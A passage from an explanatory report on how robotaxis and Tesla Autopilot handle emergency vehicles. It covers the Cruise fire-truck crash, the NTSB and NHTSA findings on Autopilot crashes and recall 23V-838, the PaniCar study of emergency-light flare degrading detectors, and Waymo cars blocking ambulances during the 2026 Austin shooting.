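A human driver relying on sight alone does worst, reaching the truck's path without braking. Cruise was right that this kind of corner is hard for people too. Transport Topics, a trucking industry news outlet, said it was unclear whether a human driver would have reacted differently.

However, people don't usually wait to see the truck. According to ABC7 News, drivers who hear a siren stay where they are even if their light is green. If a siren becomes audible when a truck doing 25 mph is 300 feet from the intersection, a driver gets about eight seconds of warning, several times what a person or a computer needs. The most useful number missing from Cruise's account is therefore the time between the first detection of the siren and the crash.

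Apart from any problem with prediction, the truck's position in the oncoming lane may have left the robotaxi less time to react. If the robotaxi was heading west, the oncoming northbound lane was the nearer one. The truck would then have come out from behind the building later than it would have in its proper lane, and the robotaxi would have reached the truck's path sooner. A slower truck, however, would have come into view earlier.

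On October 12, Cruise listed several software changes in *Improving emergency vehicle and first responder interactions* (2023). Its cars now slowed to 70 percent of the speed limit at an early sign of a nearby siren, even with no emergency vehicle in view. They could better predict whether a fire truck would continue through a red light, and how fast. They also looked for earlier places to stop before an intersection. Cruise was still improving their detection of different types of siren.

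These changes closely match the weaknesses exposed by the crash at Turk and Polk, though Cruise did not present them as a response to it. A spokesperson told NBC Bay Area only that the updates had taken effect within the previous few months, so the car that crashed may already have had some of them.

The last row of the table assumes a 25 mph speed limit and a car that has slowed to 70 percent of it. The car stops about six feet short of the center of the truck's path, but the calculation treats both vehicles as points, and half the width of a fire truck would take up most of that distance. Slowing down helps, but stopping before the intersection, as Dieterich said the cars already did, would be much safer.

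### The 168,000 encounters

In its post about the crash, Cruise said its cars had more than 168,000 "interactions" with emergency vehicles in the first seven months of 2023. It had given the CPUC the same number for "encounters" with emergency scenes over a slightly shorter period. Cruise did not define an interaction in the post. It introduced the figure by saying it had "seen an enormous number of emergency vehicles", so the count may well include fire engines passing on the other side of the road and parked ambulances.

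At the same pace, Cruise would have reached roughly 190,000 interactions by August 17. If this was its only collision with an emergency vehicle, the rate is one per 190,000 interactions. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single event, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one in 34,000 to one in 7.5 million. Cruise's fleet was having around 800 interactions aday, so at the highest rate in that range it would have collided with an emergency vehicle about every six weeks.

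The mix of encounters is a bigger problem for interpreting the crash rate than the small number of crashes. Driving past a parked ambulance is easy, and doing it thousands of times is almost no evidence of how a car handles a truck that comes out from behind a building and runs a red light. Cruise did not say how many of its interactions were of the harder kind. If it was one in a thousand, the crash was one failure in about 190 attempts rather than one in 190,000.

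A rate based on all interactions would show that Cruise's cars usually got past emergency vehicles without a collision, but it would leave out delays, since a robotaxi can block a fire engine for ten minutes without touching it.

It also wouldn't show whether human drivers do better, and the fire department's reports can't show that either. The Understanding AI newsletter article *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* used miles instead, counting about 60 fire department reports over the more than 4 million miles that Cruise and Waymo drove in the city in 2023. That is less than one report per 60,000 miles. Two emergency physicians, in New York and Virginia, said in interviews for the article that people commonly get in the way of ambulances. Its writer still guessed that robotaxis were the bigger nuisance, which seems reasonable given how long some of them stayed stuck.

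### Half the fleet

The day after the crash, the California DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet immediately while the agency investigated "concerning incidents". Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*. The other crash was a collision between an empty Cruise car and another vehicle the same night. Fortune reported that the DMV also warned it could suspend or revoke Cruise's permits if it found an unreasonable risk to the public.

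Halving the fleet would roughly halve how often Cruise cars encountered fire trucks, but it did not make each encounter safer. The limits also let Cruise run three times as many cars at night, when this crash happened, as during the day. Several industry insiders told Understanding AI that the DMV had done Cruise a favor, because fewer cars would produce fewer bad headlines while the company fixed its problems.

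One of those headlines concerned Sammy Davis, a pedestrian who was hit by a city bus on August 14, three days before the crash, and later died in the hospital. In a memo, the fire department blamed two stalled Cruise cars for delaying his ambulance. Cruise disputed this, and its video showed other cars squeezing past on the right, though Understanding AI was not sure an ambulance would have fit. One of the Cruise cars sat still for more than six minutes, including about a minute after paramedics had loaded Davis, until a fire truck backed up to let the ambulance out. The two physicians thought a one-minute delay was unlikely to have mattered with injuries that severe. The department later said its chief had not attributed the death to Cruise.

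Cruise was still running a reduced fleet on October 2, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Koopman's *Safety Analysis of Two Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Injuries* (2023) records that the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise had published its list of improvements for handling emergency vehicles only 12 days earlier, so the cars had little time to demonstrate them on the street.

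California regulators later fined Cruise after concluding that the company had not been fully truthful about the dragging, and Cruise paid the victim a settlement of roughly $10 million, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024. When NHTSA ended its investigation of Cruise's pedestrian collisions, it noted that no version of the company's driving system was still operating on public roads.

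## Tesla Autopilot crashes into parked emergency vehicles

Teslas on Autopilot have repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles with their lights flashing, often after the vehicles had been in view for several seconds. The fire truck that the Cruise car encountered at Turk and Polk, by contrast, was moving and came out from behind a building. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so each Tesla had a person at the wheel who was supposed to watch the road and brake. Federal investigators spent years studying why neither the driver nor the system stopped the car in time.

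### Culver City, January 2018

At about 8:40 a.m. on January 22, 2018, a 2014 Tesla Model S was heading south in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, near Los Angeles. Responders were dealing with a crash on the northbound side. A highway patrol car was parked on the southbound left shoulder, and a fire truck was parked diagonally across the carpool lane. Both had their emergency lights on. The Tesla hit the back of the fire truck at 31 mph. No one was in the truck, and the Tesla driver reported no injuries.

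The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the driver switched on Autopilot about halfway through a 30-mile commute. He never saw the fire truck. He told investigators that he was drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and a witness in the next lane saw him looking down at what appeared to be a phone. Records showed no calls or texts in the minutes before the crash but could not rule out that he was using an app.

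Autopilot combines cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The cruise control follows the vehicle ahead at a set time gap and returns to the driver's chosen speed when there is no vehicle ahead. The driver had set that speed to 80 mph, although he remembered setting it to 65, the speed limit. Traffic was heavy, and in the last seconds before the crash the Tesla was following a large SUV or pickup at 21 mph.

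Three to four seconds before the crash, the vehicle ahead of the Tesla moved right to go around the fire truck, a maneuver engineers call a cut-out. The Tesla's cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it accelerated the car toward 80 mph. The car detected a stationary object only 0.49 seconds before impact and sounded a warning. Its automatic emergency braking never activated, and the driver neither braked nor steered.

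A rough calculation suggests that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. If the lane cleared three seconds before impact and the Tesla then sped up steadily from 21 to 31 mph, the fire truck was about 114 feet away when the lane cleared. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have traveled 52 feet while the car kept accelerating, then needed about 32 feet to stop at 0.7 g, leaving 30 feet to spare. Automatic emergency braking had much less room because the car didn't detect the truck until it was about 22 feet away. Even full braking from that moment would have cut the impact speed only to about 20 mph, so the late detection mattered more than the failure to brake automatically.

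Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the trip, but the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 78 seconds. It detects hands by measuring torque, the slight turning force they apply to the wheel. In the last 13 minutes and 48 seconds, the car displayed four messages telling him to put his hands on the wheel and sounded one warning. It then detected no hands for the final 3 minutes and 41 seconds.

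He got no new warning in that time partly because the car had slowed down. Above 45 mph on a highway, the software waited two minutes before warning a driver, or three if it was following another vehicle. Between 8 and 25 mph, it waited ten minutes. By the time the NTSB published its findings in August 2019, Tesla had cut the low-speed wait to two minutes.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, to a design that let him disengage from driving, and to his use of the system in ways Tesla had warned against. The agency had already criticized the design after a fatal Autopilot crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016. It said that torque on the steering wheel is a poor measure of a driver's attention because driving is mainly a visual task. In 2017 it asked six carmakers to develop better ways to monitor drivers, and two years later all of them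 except Tesla had responded.

In response to the Culver City findings, Tesla said its data showed that drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance" (Fortune, 2019). Tesla added that the system repeatedly reminds drivers to stay attentive and locks them out if they ignore the warnings.

### Sixteen crashes in ten states

NHTSA, which can order recalls, opened its own investigation on August 13, 2021. By then it had reports of eleven crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas on Autopilot hit vehicles stopped at first responder scenes. The earliest was in Culver City. The investigation, PE21-020, was a preliminary evaluation, which NHTSA uses to decide whether a suspected defect needs deeper study. On June 8, 2022, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, covering an estimated 830,000 cars.

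NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) lists 16 crashes in ten states and records 15 injuries and one death. The agency had by then added six crashes to its original list and dropped one, in Laguna Beach, California, because the Tesla had hit a vehicle parked out of traffic with its lights off. Not all the struck vehicles belonged to first responders. The one in Mount Pleasant, South Carolina, was a crash attenuator truck, which carries a large cushion on the back to protect road crews.

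All 16 crashes happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road Tesla designed Autosteer for. In the crashes with available video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. A car at 65 mph covers about 760 feet in that time. With a 1.5-second reaction and hard braking, it needs about 345 feet to stop, so a driver who looked up halfway through those eight seconds could still have avoided the crash.

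Forward collision warnings sounded immediately before impact in most of the crashes, and automatic emergency braking activated in about half. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact, which is too late for a driver to do much. Crashes with such a late handover still count in the federal figures, because since 2021 NHTSA has required carmakers to report crashes in which driver assistance was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

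In the eleven crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Yet by Tesla's own test, most of these drivers were meeting the system's requirements. The cars had detected hands on the wheel in all eleven crashes, unlike in Culver City, and nine drivers received no attention alert until the last minute before the crash. Four of those nine received none at all during that stretch of Autopilot use.

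NHTSA also examined 191 Autopilot crashes of all kinds. It excluded 85 because of outside factors, such as another driver's actions, or because it had too little information. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor appeared to be that the driver intervened ineffectively or not at all. In about a quarter, the driver was using the system in conditions where Tesla's manual warned that it might not work properly, such as on ordinary roads or in rain, snow or ice.

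The agency said that driver misuse doesn't necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the system's design or operation makes the misuse foreseeable. The upgraded investigation therefore looked at whether Autopilot was making drivers worse at supervising it.

Tesla had meanwhile used software updates to improve how its cars detected emergency lights in low light, and on October 12, 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the updates. The updates suggest that Tesla saw room for improvement at night, but they don't show that poor detection of these lights caused any of the crashes. One of the 16 crashes happened after that request, in January 2022 at Desert Center, California. NHTSA did not say whether that car had the new software.

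### The recall and the closing report

On October 16, 2023, NHTSA began a series of meetings with Tesla about its findings. On December 12, Tesla filed recall 23V-838, which covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly all the Teslas on US roads. The fix was a wireless software update. In the filing, Tesla accepted that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". But according to Electrek (2024), Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's finding that poor driver monitoring had led to the crashes.

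The update had five parts, which NHTSA set out in a later letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk. With that setting on, turning the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer also cancels the cruise control, and the car slows noticeably.
- The car demands more attention when it approaches traffic controls away from highways.
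- It monitors the driver more closely just after Autopilot starts.
- Drivers lose Autopilot for a week if the car has to shut it off three or five times, depending on whether a cabin camera is available.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, attention alerts are larger and higher on the screen.

All five of the recall's changes concern the driver. Because none improves the car's ability to detect a fire truck in its lane, the recall could prevent a crash like the one in Culver City only by getting the driver to watch the road.

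NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation, EA22-002, on April 25, 2024. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency reviewed 956 reported crashes and excluded 489, for example because Autopilot was off, another vehicle was at fault or there was too little data. In 145 of the remaining 467 crashes, the Tesla lost grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road. In another 111, the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer while turning the wheel, and the car left its lane.

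The remaining 211 were frontal collisions with something in the Tesla's path. This group includes the emergency vehicle crashes that started the investigation, but NHTSA did not give an updated count of those. Thirteen of the 211 crashes killed a total of 14 people. NHTSA also reported 49 injuries, but *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives that number for only the 143 frontal crashes up to August 2022, so the total for all 211 is probably higher.

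For 109 of those 143 earlier crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

More than half of these drivers had at least five seconds to react. In a partly different set of 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78 percent steered that late or not at all. NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

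### Whether the recall worked

On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another, RQ24-009, to check whether the recall had fixed the problem. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five happened after Autosteer was accidentally switched off, so all three crash types had continued. NHTSA recorded no injuries in these 20 crashes.

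Twenty crashes in about four months, among some two million cars, show that the update did not end the problem. Judging whether it reduced the problem requires knowing how many miles the updated cars had driven on Autopilot. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly Autopilot mileage with and without the update.

The agency also had more specific doubts about the update. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, its test center found no difference in when the warnings started before and after the update. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars that received the update, so owners had to find it in a menu, and they could turn it off again even while driving. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had left two other changes out of the recall, one meant to reduce crashes on wet roads and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes.

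Tesla's answers were due on July 1, 2024, but NHTSA (2024) noted in an August memo that it had given the company more time for some of them. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion since. If so, the adequacy of the recall is still unsettled more than two years after the agency began asking about it.

By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the recalled cars (98.8 percent) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That installation rate is very high for a recall, but it doesn't show how many owners turned on the optional setting or whether drivers now watch the road.

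In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois asked the Transportation Department to act on Tesla drivers who fall asleep, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). He cited 43 videos found by NBC News of people apparently asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. He also asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when something blocks the cabin camera, a condition the agency's test center had tried two years earlier. The videos involve both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver assistance system, and don't show how often drivers fall asleep.

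Tesla's claim that Autopilot users crash less often is hard to check. NHTSA found that Tesla learned automatically about crashes mostly when an airbag or similar device went off, and that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. Tesla's published figures generally count only those more severe crashes. The figures can still be useful if Tesla counts crashes without Autopilot the same way, but a fair comparison must also account for highway driving having fewer crashes per mile than city driving.

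Outsiders often can't examine individual crashes. In *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, Lambert (2026) matched a fatal 2025 crash in Missouri to Tesla's report to NHTSA. The report showed driver assistance was on and the car was going 73 mph, but Tesla had blacked out the account of the crash. In a 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office questioned Tesla's safety statistics, including a claim of "85% less crashes" based on a revised method.

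### Why the cars did not stop

Each of these crashes happened because the car didn't stop for the vehicle in its lane and the driver didn't stop the car. NHTSA published far more about the drivers than about the software, so the explanations for the car's failure are less certain.

One likely cause is that driving software tends to discount stationary objects when the car is moving fast. Radar precisely measures how fast something is approaching, but it is worse at judging height and exact position. To a car doing 65 mph, an overhead sign, a bridge and a stopped fire truck all appear to approach at 65 mph. A car that braked for all of them would be unusable and might cause rear-end crashes. So designers have often made cars ignore stationary radar echoes unless another sensor confirms them. Tesla told the NTSB that the emergency braking on the Culver City car needed agreement between the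 radar and the camera.

Tesla's manual warned owners that the cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph and when the vehicle ahead moves out of the way. The Culver City car was going less than half that speed when the SUV ahead of it left the lane, so the SUV's move was probably a bigger factor in that crash than speed. The camera and radar then had only a few seconds to detect the truck.

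Other cars struggle with this too. In 2018, Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing program, ran preliminary tests of ten models, and several performed inadequately on stationary vehicles. The tests included cut-outs, in which the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped vehicle. But a sudden reveal can't explain most of the crashes in NHTSA's file. Where the scene was visible for eight seconds, it was probably in view of the car's sensors for a long time too.

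The fire truck's angle may also have mattered. A separate NTSB investigator's report on Culver City (2019) described the truck as "canted left facing". Fire crews often park at an angle to shield people working beyond the truck. A camera system learns what vehicles look like from examples, and most trucks that a car follows show a square back end, while an angled truck shows a corner and part of one side. Tesla told the NTSB that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent its system's classification of a vehicle.

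This explanation is plausible but untested. Investigators did not have the camera data from Culver City, so they could not see how the software had classified the truck. NHTSA did not publish the angles of the other struck vehicles, which are needed to tell whether angled trucks are overrepresented.

Newer Tesla software has also missed vehicles ahead. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation of Full Self-Driving, which concerns crashes in which conditions on the road impaired the cameras' view. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), the document that opened the new stage, reports that in each of a group of these crashes, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it. The crashes were not at emergency scenes, but they show that a camera's view can deteriorate without the car warning its driver in time.

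### Flashing lights and cameras

Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) tested in *PaniCar* whether emergency lights can make a vehicle harder for a computer to detect.

The experiments measured the confidence score that object detection software gives each object it marks in an image. The score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely the detection is to be correct. The car ignores any object that scores below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold makes the car react to fewer objects that aren't there, but also makes it miss more real ones.

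In the main experiment, the researchers used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic fitted with red and blue lights. The video lasted 30 seconds, with the lights off for the first half and on for the second. They ran it through four widely used detectors. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and for three of the detectors they fell below 0.4 at times. In one pair of frames, a detector's confidence that the object was a car fell from 0.98 to 0.03.

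The cause appears to be flare, the glare and streaks that a bright light produces inside a lens. Flare changed the colors of the car in the image. In a test with one of the other cameras, the scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor in the laboratory showed that the lights flashed at the same rate. This is good evidence that the flashes caused the changes in the scores.

The researchers repeated the test on footage from seven driver assistance systems, two built into cars and five sold as separate devices, and found similar drops. They also tried 14 flashing patterns, seven on each of two sets of lights, and the set made a large difference. One detector found the car with a confidence of at least 0.9 in about 90 percent of frames with blue lights, but its confidence was below 0.4 in about 20 percent of frames with red and blue lights.

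Darkness made the problem much worse. In tests with a phone camera five meters from a car with flashing lights, one detector's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in the dark. Flare is therefore an unlikely explanation for the Culver City crash, which happened at 8:40 in the morning. The results fit better with Tesla's decision to improve light detection in low light.

Another reason for caution is that the detector's confidence would recover between flashes. At 1.3 flashes a second, a scene visible for eight seconds would produce about ten. Feldman and colleagues tested three trackers, programs that follow an object from frame to frame, and none made up for the lost detections. Even so, a detector that finds a fire truck in most frames has still found it, and whether the car then brakes depends on planning software that the researchers could not test.

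The researchers acknowledged that they had no access to Tesla's own detector, so their results may not match what happened in the real crashes. NHTSA told them it was aware of some driver assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. Tesla replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its program for rewarding people who report security flaws. That was an odd reply to a finding about ordinary police lights, although the paper also covers deliberate attacks.

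While trying to fix the problem, the researchers found that a well-known training set of 100,000 driving images lacked night scenes with active emergency lights. They made their own by adding artificial lights to about 27,500 night images, then retrained the detectors on them, alongside software that removes flare. On two of the detectors, this raised average confidence by 0.20 and the lowest scores by 0.33, and the method ran fast enough for use in a moving car. Existing flare removal methods made the images look better but did little to improve detection.

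### Why the drivers did not stop them

The evidence on drivers is much stronger because it comes from logs and video of more than a hundred crashes. Most drivers had enough time to react but did nothing until the last second. The main disagreement is over who was responsible for that.

Tesla bases its case on its manual, in which it told owners to keep their hands on the wheel, watch the road at all times and never depend on the cruise control to slow the car enough. But the Culver City driver had bought his car from a private seller and never read the manual, though a Tesla salesman had shown him how to use Autopilot. The driver called the system reliable and knew that it did not fully drive the car.

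His experience may help explain the crash. When a system handles thousands of ordinary situations correctly, its driver has less and less reason to watch, but then has to take over within three seconds. Touching the wheel satisfies the torque sensor even if the driver isn't looking at the road, which is how eleven drivers could have their hands on the wheel and still not react to an emergency scene ahead.

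NHTSA compared Autopilot with similar systems from other carmakers and called Tesla "an industry outlier". In the other systems it tested, lane-centering paused when the driver steered a little, then resumed by itself. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering, and Autosteer switched off if the driver pushed harder, which made extra work for drivers who wanted to stay involved. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control, while other companies used words such as "assist" or "team".

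This comparison is the best argument that Autopilot's design is partly responsible for the crashes, since drivers of other brands are presumably no more careful by nature. Crash rates would make the argument stronger. NHTSA said it had not relied on a simple comparison of report counts, because companies learn about crashes in different ways. It looked at how the crashes happened and whether an attentive driver could have avoided them. This shows that many were avoidable, but not how many more there were than with another system or with no assistance.

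### How far the evidence applies to robotaxis

The cause that NHTSA documented best, drivers not supervising Autopilot closely enough, does not exist in a robotaxi, which has no supervising driver. The changes in the Tesla recall, such as larger alerts and week-long suspensions, would therefore do nothing for a driverless car.

The number of crashes is also a poor measure of how often software fails to notice a parked fire truck. When an Autopilot driver braked in time, there was no crash to report, so NHTSA's 16 cases include only those in which the driver also failed to brake in time. The software may have missed many more emergency vehicles. A robotaxi has no driver as a backup, and its remote staff can't be relied on to brake when a collision is three seconds away.

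Differences in equipment make the comparison even harder. Many robotaxis carry lidar, which can detect a solid object without first recognizing it as a truck. Feldman and colleagues tested only camera images, so their results matter most for vehicles that rely on cameras alone. They noted that the industry was moving toward systems without radar.

The 16 crashes happened on highways, where the Teslas kept going, while most of San Francisco's reports concern robotaxis that stopped on city streets and stayed in the way. Fixing one problem could make the other worse, for example if a company made its cars stop more readily for anything with flashing lights.

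The cut-out at Culver City applies more directly to robotaxis. When a large SUV ahead changes lanes, a robotaxi can also have three or four seconds to respond to a fire truck across its lane, and its software has to brake without help.

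## The Austin shooting response of March 2026

At 1:58 a.m. on Sunday, March 1, 2026, the first emergency call came in about a shooting near Buford's Backyard Beer Garden, a bar on West Sixth Street in downtown Austin, Texas. A gunman killed three people and injured 15 others before police shot him dead. As ambulances converged on the area, several Waymo robotaxis stopped in their way, and responders struggled to get them moving again. The problem differed from the one in NHTSA's Tesla investigation, where cars hit emergency vehicles because neither the car nor the driver braked in time.

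### Nueces Street and Guadalupe Street

Police chief Lisa Davis told city council members in April that the first officers and paramedics responded within 57 seconds, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026). About eight minutes after the first call, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street, a block and a half from the bar, and blocked an ambulance, which turned around and took another route. Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, described the blockage at the same meeting, which The Austin Chronicle covered.

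A bystander's video, nearly two minutes long, shows the car sideways across the road with the ambulance behind it and a woman pleading with the car to go. An officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and contacted Waymo by scanning a code on the side of the car. He took another 30 seconds to get in and nearly a minute to take manual control and drive the car into a parking garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*. Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes.

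Minutes after the ambulance rerouted, firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh Streets. They reported four or five Waymos stacked up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police used hand signals to tell the cars to continue south. Battalion chief Matt Holmes said they tried for several minutes, through several light cycles, but it didn't work. The cars moved only after responders reached Waymo's remote assistance staff.

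The backup at Guadalupe was arguably a worse failure than the car on Nueces that the video made famous, because it involved more cars, took longer to clear, and affected more than one ambulance.

### The car that stopped in the middle of a turn

Waymo said a rider had hailed the car after the shooting. As the car neared the pickup point, it "identified a road blockage and began executing a U-turn", the company told FOX 7 Austin in *Austin 6th Street shooting*. Another ambulance then appeared during the turn, and the car briefly yielded, according to Waymo's account in The Dallas Express.

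If this account is accurate, each decision was reasonable by itself. The car detected that the road was blocked and tried to leave, which is what responders want. It then gave way to an ambulance, as the law requires. But a car halfway through a U-turn takes up most of the width of the street, so stopping there is one of the least helpful ways to yield. A person would probably have finished the turn or backed up toward the curb.

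The video is consistent with a planning failure of this kind. Fox News described the car as intermittently moving and stopping, as it might if its software kept starting the maneuver and then yielding to the ambulance it was blocking. The car may have been waiting for the ambulance to pass, which the ambulance couldn't do until the car moved. Waymo has not published the logs needed to confirm this.

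Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon safety expert, told Axios that people have "an amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation" and that machine learning is at its worst in such situations. That seems right about the whole scene, with its crowds, police cars and ambulances. But an emergency vehicle arriving while a car is making a U-turn is not especially unusual, and engineers could describe it with a few positions and speeds and test it thousands of times.

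A similar incident followed within about three months. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes body camera video, released in June 2026, of a Dallas County deputy constable having to manually drive an empty Waymo away after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building. Waymo told KERA News (2026) that the car was making a three-point turn to leave, as other cars were doing, and was yielding to passing traffic when an officer walked up to it. The company said that the street stayed clear and other vehicles got by, whereas DeLatte describes the car as blocking emergency crews. On either account, the car had again paused partway through turning around, and a deputy with more urgent work had to move it.

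### Hand signals and traffic lights

William White, an Austin police lieutenant, told the council members that since July 2023 his department had seen automated vehicles struggle with people directing traffic. He said the vehicles were "complying more with traffic signals than they are with the officers".

To follow a hand signal, the software has to pick out the person directing traffic from everyone else in the road, track their arm movements over a second or two and work out which vehicle they are addressing. It then has to let that instruction override a traffic light that it can read with near certainty. Obeying a signal to stop is fairly low-risk, because a mistaken stop usually just annoys people. But a car that wrongly thinks an officer has waved it through a red light could drive into cross traffic or a crowd. A cautious developer would therefore require much more confidence before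 the car obeys a signal to go, which is the signal the officers at Guadalupe were giving.

In 2024, Waymo said its cars could stop when police used appropriate hand signals, but did not mention signals to go, according to Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024). The cars did not reliably stop, either. On October 19, 2024, one Waymo ignored police directions and drove past security near a big football game in Austin. Another ignored officers working at Riverside Drive and Interstate 35. According to the police report, the officers were in uniform, with emergency lights and sirens on, and "the vehicle failed to yield to either of us".

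The traffic light can't fully explain why the cars stayed stopped on March 1, though. The light at Guadalupe changed several times, so the cars presumably had a green light more than once, and a car that was only obeying the signal would have left on the first one. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles* mentions a second Waymo that froze because of heavy foot traffic. If that car was at the front, the others may just have been waiting behind it. Alternatively, the cars' routes may have required a turn onto a street that responders had closed, and the software may have waited for it to reopen instead of continuing south. The software may also have treated the officers as pedestrians too close to the car's path.

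Each explanation would call for a different fix. Better gesture recognition would do little to help a car that already recognizes the officer's gestures but won't drive near a crowd.

The stack also shows a risk of running the same software across a fleet, as companies generally do. A scene that stops one of the cars is likely to stop the next four as well. Human drivers, by contrast, do different things at a confusing intersection, and once one of them goes, others tend to follow.

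### An exclusion zone that came late and too small

Austin has a system that is meant to keep robotaxis away from major emergencies. The city's dispatch computer automatically emails the companies, and the city expects them to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet away for one hour, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Update* (Bray, 2025), a city staff presentation given seven months before the shooting. The city can only ask for this, because a 2017 state law bars Texas cities from making companies exclude their cars from an area or hand over data (Austin Monitor, 2023).

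City staff said that on March 1 the companies did not draw the zone quickly or at the expected size. Patterson said the zone was "significantly smaller" than 1,000 feet but did not say by how much.

A circle with a 1,000-foot radius covers about 72 acres, while one with a 500-foot radius covers about 18. Assuming downtown blocks are 300 to 400 feet long, the car on Nueces was about 450 to 600 feet from the bar. It should have been well inside the expected 1,000-foot zone but could have been outside a 500-foot one.

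The delay in setting up the zone probably mattered at least as much as the zone's size. Waymo's car reached Nueces about eight minutes after the first call. In that time, the dispatch system had to send the email, the company had to act on it and the cars had to receive the new boundary. Public accounts don't give times for these steps, so it isn't clear whether the city or Waymo accounted for more of the delay. A zone in place by 2:03 would probably have stopped the car from accepting a pickup near the bar. If the zone had arrived at 2:06, the car would already have been inside it and would have had to get out, which it failed to do.

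Exclusion zones can also strand riders, since someone who hails a car just after a shooting may be trying to get away from it, and a properly drawn zone would keep the car from reaching them. The city's request implies that keeping streets clear for ambulances matters more, which is hard to dispute when 15 people are injured.

Waymo said it had updated its rules for exclusion zones around significant events and that they now match or exceed what the city asks for. This is the most concrete change it has announced in response to the shooting, but it doesn't address hand signals and depends on someone sending an alert. Dallas was still working out its procedures for automated vehicles in March (The Texas Tribune, 2026), which may be one reason a Waymo was near the gas explosion there.

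### The effect on patients and Waymo's reply

Christa Stedman, a captain with the ambulance service, told Axios that the car "did briefly interfere with access for one ambulance" (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). She added that the officer resolved it quickly, without a significant impact on patient care or the overall response. Her account is believable because paramedics had responded long before the car stopped on Nueces, and the blocked ambulance had another way around.

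But Stedman was talking about one car and one ambulance. City officials also said in April that the blockage on Nueces had not affected care. Holmes described several ambulances backing up at Guadalupe while crews waved at the cars for minutes, and the Chronicle gives no figure for how long those ambulances waited. The statements about Nueces therefore do not establish that care was unaffected throughout the night.

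Five council members wrote to Waymo that it was "unacceptable" for responders to have to turn their attention to moving a car. They invited the company to the joint committee meeting on April 29, but Waymo declined the Friday before, according to *April 29 Special Called Joint Committee Meeting on Autonomous Vehicles* (Qadri, 2026), a notice from one of the five. Waymo said it declined because it had already held the necessary conversations with all five council offices, more than 15 city officials and the highest levels of state government, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It said it had answered all their questions and given them a "detailed and confidential overview", including lessons learned and planned improvements.

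Private briefings may well have been more candid than a public meeting, but the officials who got the full account can't share it. Nobody else can check whether Waymo has fixed what went wrong, and other cities and robotaxi companies can't learn from it. Qadri said he hoped the other companies operating in Austin would take lessons from that night, though most of the detail they would need is confidential.

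### A hose line and a police standoff

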